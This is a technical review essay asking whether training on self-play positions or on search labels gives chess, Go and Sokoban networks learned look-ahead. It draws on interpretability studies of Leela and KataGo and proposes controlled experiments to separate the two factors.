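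Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, since playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. Their transformer experiment supports this because it makes convolution a less likely cause, but every program they tested combines self-play with a deep network. Testing a network of similar strength that learned without self-play would help to separate the two. If it had the same weakness, self-play's narrow choice of positions would be a less convincing explanation.

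### Starting games somewhere else

Self-play games can start from positions other than the opening. Go-Exploit (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) keeps an archive of interesting positions from earlier play and starts new self-play games from them. The search and the final result still provide the labels, so only the choice of positions changes.

Starting self-play games from varied positions beyond the opening has three advantages. Positions deep in the game come up more often, including ones the current player would seldom reach from the opening. The games are shorter, so the same computing power yields more independent results for the value network to learn from. And because the starting positions already vary, the program needs fewer random moves, which add noise to the results.

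In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned from fewer games than standard AlphaZero and became stronger in direct play. These tests measured ordinary strength, so they don't show whether the method would resist an adversary. An archive filled by the program's own play may also lack the positions an adversary would look for.

KataGo also trains on positions from outside self-play. *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which about 5 to 10% of the training data involved such positions, some with a "hint" that made the search explore a surprising move more. According to KataGo's documentation, the benefit is mild against some opponents and noticeable for analyzing human games, which contain many situations that self-play doesn't.

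The most thorough trial of this idea used a single Go problem from 1713, whose fight is so unusual that ordinary Go programs misjudge it. In 2019, KataGo trained on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games began from the problem or from positions in known attempts to solve it, and the other 30% were normal games to preserve its general skill. Jane Street says KataGo received no information about the best moves in these positions.

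By the end of the week, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that human analysts had found and proposed three new ones. The best known line had Black winning by three points, and KataGo's new moves turned this into a win for White by one or two. So the AlphaZero loop can produce good labels for positions far outside its normal experience if enough games start there.

This case was easier than defending against cyclic attacks because the developers knew exactly which position to start from and could devote most of the training to it. Even so, KataGo found one of the strangest known moves only in the last few days of training, and a volunteer later spent almost a year training a stronger network for the same problem.

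## Whether self-play's positions are what produce look-ahead

A network trained only to predict moves in recorded games never has to play on from a position it has spoiled. It may predict well in ordinary positions just by recognizing patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. A network that has to play on after its own errors would need more than this, because a move that fits a familiar pattern can lose a piece two moves later. On this hypothesis, a network learns to look ahead because it trains on positions from its own games.

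The hypothesis is that on-policy data both produces learned look-ahead and makes it reliable. Learned look-ahead means that the network represents future moves within a single pass and uses them to choose the present one. These are separate claims, because a network could work out the right continuation and still play a different move.

### How positions and labels could encourage look-ahead

In supervised training, the loss on a position is the same whether the network, a person or another program reached it. Training on positions the network reached itself can therefore encourage look-ahead only by changing how often the training data includes positions that call for it.

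Suppose look-ahead improves the prediction in a share q of the training positions, and lowers the loss there by g on average. It also takes up parameters that could have recognized more patterns, which raises the average loss by c. Training then favors look-ahead if

q × g > c

The choice of positions affects q, and the choice of labels affects g. In an example with invented numbers, c is 0.03. For amateur games labeled with the players' own moves, q might be 4% and g only 0.4, because amateurs often miss the tactic. The product is 0.016, which is below c, so pattern matching wins. Search labels for the same positions might raise g to 1 and the product to 0.04. Keeping the human labels but doubling q to 8% gives 0.032. Either change alone would raise the product above c. Real training has no such sharp threshold, but the example shows why we can't tell from a network trained on both self-play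 positions and search labels which of them mattered.

q may also not be larger in self-play than in games between people. Amateurs often leave pieces undefended, which creates tactical chances. In AlphaZero-style self-play, the search filters out many such moves before they are played. For the same reason, this kind of self-play is a poor example of a network playing on from positions its own errors led to.

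### Look-ahead inside Leela's policy network

The main evidence of learned look-ahead in chess comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, in which Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's policy network without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps separate internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads move information between squares.

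The researchers wanted positions in which simple patterns were unlikely to be enough. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a smaller, weaker Leela network did not. In one, White moves a knight, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate. The checkmate is the third move because these studies count each player's move separately.

They used activation patching to find out which squares the network's choice depended on. They altered one detail of the board in a way that strongly affected the network's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran the network on the original board and replaced the activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. In layer 10, doing this at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50%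 to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square.

One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the weight for this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

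Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. If the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

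Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The test used only puzzles Leela had solved, so the 92% isn't an estimate of how often it looks ahead in ordinary play.

A detailed tactical pattern and a short calculation aren't sharply distinct. A network that has seen thousands of similar checkmates might treat the rook's landing square as part of a pattern, but that pattern includes a future move, and the interventions show that the network's present choice depends on that move. This meets the definition of learned look-ahead, even if the computation looks nothing like a search.

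### How far ahead, and in which positions

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe recovered some information about where the seventh move would land, but its accuracy was low. The count includes both sides' moves, so "seven moves ahead" means four moves by the player and three replies.

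The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and less in other puzzles. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues' results were weaker in puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares. Their average results are weighted toward one kind of tactic, because the first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of the puzzles they selected, compared with 47% before selection.

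Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. Cruz also studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles and found that disturbing the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents more than one continuation, but falls well short of showing that the network searches through them systematically.

All these results come from difficult puzzles. They show that the network can look ahead, but not how much of its strength in a normal game depends on looking ahead.

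### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked for puzzles in which the same network computes the solution but doesn't play it. They got a move from every layer by switching off the contributions of all later layers and feeding the result to the policy output. The moves generally improved with depth. In a tournament, the network was rated 1082 when stopped after layer 10, 1670 when stopped just before the final layer, and 2268 when run in full.

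In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the correct move first but the full network did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles, using the same difficulty filters that gave 23,601 solved puzzles. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct moves before it had been played.

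The look-ahead tests gave similar results on forgotten and solved puzzles. The landing square of the third move was again unusually important, and zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones.

The network usually drops the solution late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have displaced it. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

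Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They used Stockfish 8's handwritten formulas for king safety and threats to find a direction in the activations that makes the network's preferred moves safer. Pushing the activations the opposite way, just before the final layer, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This doesn't prove that the push uncovered solutions the network had already found. Most of the answers are sacrifices or other forcing moves, so a more aggressive network should solve more puzzles anyway. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with the same push, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before and 62.4% of the forgotten ones. That gap is expected if solutions already inside the network are easier to bring out, but the forgotten puzzles may also be easier.

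The preference for safety isn't simply a defect. The final layer adds about 600 Elo points in games, so removing it to correct the preference would make the network play much worse. On the general puzzles, pushing the network toward aggression let it solve 519 it had missed but made it miss 129 it had solved. The paper doesn't report how this push affects whole games.

### Good labels for positions that didn't come up

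Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the training labels caused the forgetting. They ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, with its training settings, to see what labels it would have produced. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. These positions most likely never occurred in training, but if they had, the labels would have trained the network to play the solution.

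This is the best evidence that the choice of positions affects how reliably Leela uses its look-ahead, but it counts against the idea that self-play supplies the positions needed. Quiet moves are presumably sensible in most self-play positions, and the network seems to have carried a preference for them over to positions where they are wrong.

Lichess takes its puzzles from games between people, so recorded human games may contain more of the positions that would correct this fault than strong self-play does. The largest ChessBench network, which learned from such games, solved 95.4% of the general puzzles, while Leela's policy solved 88.6%. Part of that gap probably comes from the ChessBench network rating every legal move, since Monroe and colleagues report that doing the same raised a newer Leela network's score from 93.5% to 97.2%.

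*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic failure in BT4, another Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed a different white pawn, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the internal feature that detects it had almost the same effect.

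Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrated its defensive needs. The checkmate is only one move away, so depth can't be the problem. We can't tell from a single position how common such failures are, but the explanation fits the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues found in many more positions.

Leela was trained on self-play and can look ahead, but its final move doesn't always follow from that look-ahead. Self-play similarly left KataGo vulnerable to cyclic attacks. Self-play might still make look-ahead more reliable than training on recorded games does, but testing that would require the same measurements on a network trained on recorded games.

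### Two factors that change together

Leela differs from a network trained on human moves in both the positions it was trained on and their labels. The table arranges the networks by these two factors. None of the papers makes this comparison.

| Source of positions | Labels from people's moves | Labels from search |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games between people | Chess-GPT, Maia | ChessBench networks |
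| Self-play | Empty | Leela |

Chess-GPT and Leela differ in both their training positions and the source of their move labels, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Unlike Leela, Chess-GPT also has to work out the board from a list of moves. Comparing ChessBench with Leela is a better way to study the effect of positions because both use search labels, though the labels come from different kinds of search. The missing combination is self-play positions with human move labels, which would require people, or a network that imitates them, to choose moves in those positions.

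Filling in the table would require testing the networks in the top row for look-ahead, which none of the studies discussed here did. Karvonen probed Chess-GPT for the board state and the players' skill, but not for future moves. Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins, patterns a network could use without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the ChessBench network may have learned look-ahead, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength, but they didn't test it. Equal strength is weak evidence for this, since two networks can play equally well by different means.

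### Leela didn't train on its own positions

Even Leela's place in the table needs a qualification, because the network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by supervised training on the results of searches guided by an earlier model. Its training positions came from another network's self-play, and in this respect it resembles a move-imitation network.

If look-ahead developed only in networks trained on positions that their own errors led to, it shouldn't have appeared here. This is strong evidence against the strict claim. A weaker claim is still possible, that positions from a strong program's self-play encourage look-ahead whether or not the network being trained played the games. The earlier model may also have shared many of the new network's weaknesses, so the positions could have been close to on-policy.

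Monroe and colleagues trained a newer Leela network in a similar way, on a fixed collection of self-play games by another network. They kept only games played after that network's strength had leveled off, which excluded the crude mistakes of its early training. Without search, the resulting policy finished 75 Elo points above the largest ChessBench network in a tournament. Evidently a network can play very well without training on positions from its own early mistakes.

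In preliminary experiments, Monroe and colleagues also compared training on games generated by convolutional networks with training on games generated by transformers. The resulting networks were almost equally strong. They infer that the strength of the search matters far more than which network guides it. The result concerns playing strength, not look-ahead, and both sets of games came from strong self-play, so it doesn't show what would happen if human games replaced them. But it gives little reason to think that a network needs positions that match its own errors.

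### Sokoban agents with no search to copy

An agent that learns Sokoban by trial and error has the opposite combination. It trains on positions from its own play, but without search labels. In this puzzle, the player must push boxes onto targets in a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the level impossible, and the agent has to continue from the positions its mistakes produce.

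In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned only from rewards, without an expert's moves or a program for simulating future positions. Its network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next, and it updates this memory three times before each move.

The researchers trained probes on the memory at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate, as would be expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

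Researchers built levels with a short and a long route to test whether the plans controlled the agent's behavior. They altered the agent's memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent toward the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

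Bush and colleagues tested a copy of the agent saved after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it tended to solve with extra computing time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined how an agent of the same design builds its plans. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in the agent's memory represent planned moves. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

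The network's weights extend a route square by square, forward from a box and backward from a target. An obstacle creates negative values that spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can take its place. If two routes conflict at a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more agents trained from different random starting weights.

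So a network can learn to plan without any search to copy. But training on its own positions may not be the reason, because the training signal was different too. Rewards depend on whether a sequence of moves eventually works, whereas a move-imitation network gets a separate label for each move. A useful control would be to train an identical network to copy the successful agent's moves from recorded levels. If it developed the same plans, learning from its own mistakes would be unnecessary in Sokoban as well.

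The recurrent design may also make planning easier to learn, although Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a more ordinary network. Sokoban has no opponent, and a route across a grid is a much simpler plan than a chess variation that includes the opponent's replies.

Learning from its own mistakes also did not make the agent's planning work at every scale. The agent trained on 10 × 10 boards, and Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept longer plans stable.

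Leela learned look-ahead from another network's games, and the Sokoban agents learned to plan without search labels. Both were trained on a signal that depends on events several moves later. That signal could be the more important cause of look-ahead, but two cases from such different games are not enough to establish it. A small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in trees is a further hint. Jenner and colleagues cite it as a network with an interpretable reasoning algorithm, and it had no games of its own to learn from.

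### Testing positions and labels separately

The easiest next step would be to run Jenner and colleagues' tests on existing networks. Maia-3 is a convenient choice because, like Leela, it keeps separate activations for each square and scores each move from its start and end squares. If Maia-3 used future moves in the puzzles it solves, human positions with human labels would be enough to produce look-ahead. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since either the positions or the labels could be responsible.

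The next network to test would be the ChessBench network trained on best moves, which chooses a move in a single pass, as Leela's policy does. If it looks ahead, that would show that training on search labels for positions from people's games can produce look-ahead. The tests should use puzzles that all the networks solve, because a stronger network solves harder puzzles and could seem to look further ahead for that reason alone.

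A controlled experiment would train networks of one design on equal numbers of positions:

- positions from people's games, labeled with the moves people played;
- the same positions, labeled by Leela's search;
- positions from another network's self-play, labeled by the same search;
- positions the network itself reaches when it plays without search, also labeled by that search.

The first two networks differ only in their labels. Comparing the networks trained on search labels would show whether self-play positions matter, and whether it matters that they are the network's own. Each comparison should measure both the strength of the look-ahead effects and the share of puzzles in which the network drops a solution it had found. Otherwise, a change that makes look-ahead more reliable could be mistaken for one that creates it.

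A smaller test of reliability could use forgotten puzzles. One copy of Leela's network could train further on some of these puzzles with search labels, and another on the same number of ordinary self-play positions. If the first copy also stopped dropping solutions in new puzzles with different tactics, the likely cause would be positions missing from self-play. If it improved only on tactics like those it had practiced, it would probably have learned a set of exceptions. Both copies should also play whole games, because a network that learns to sacrifice more often could solve more puzzles but lose more games.
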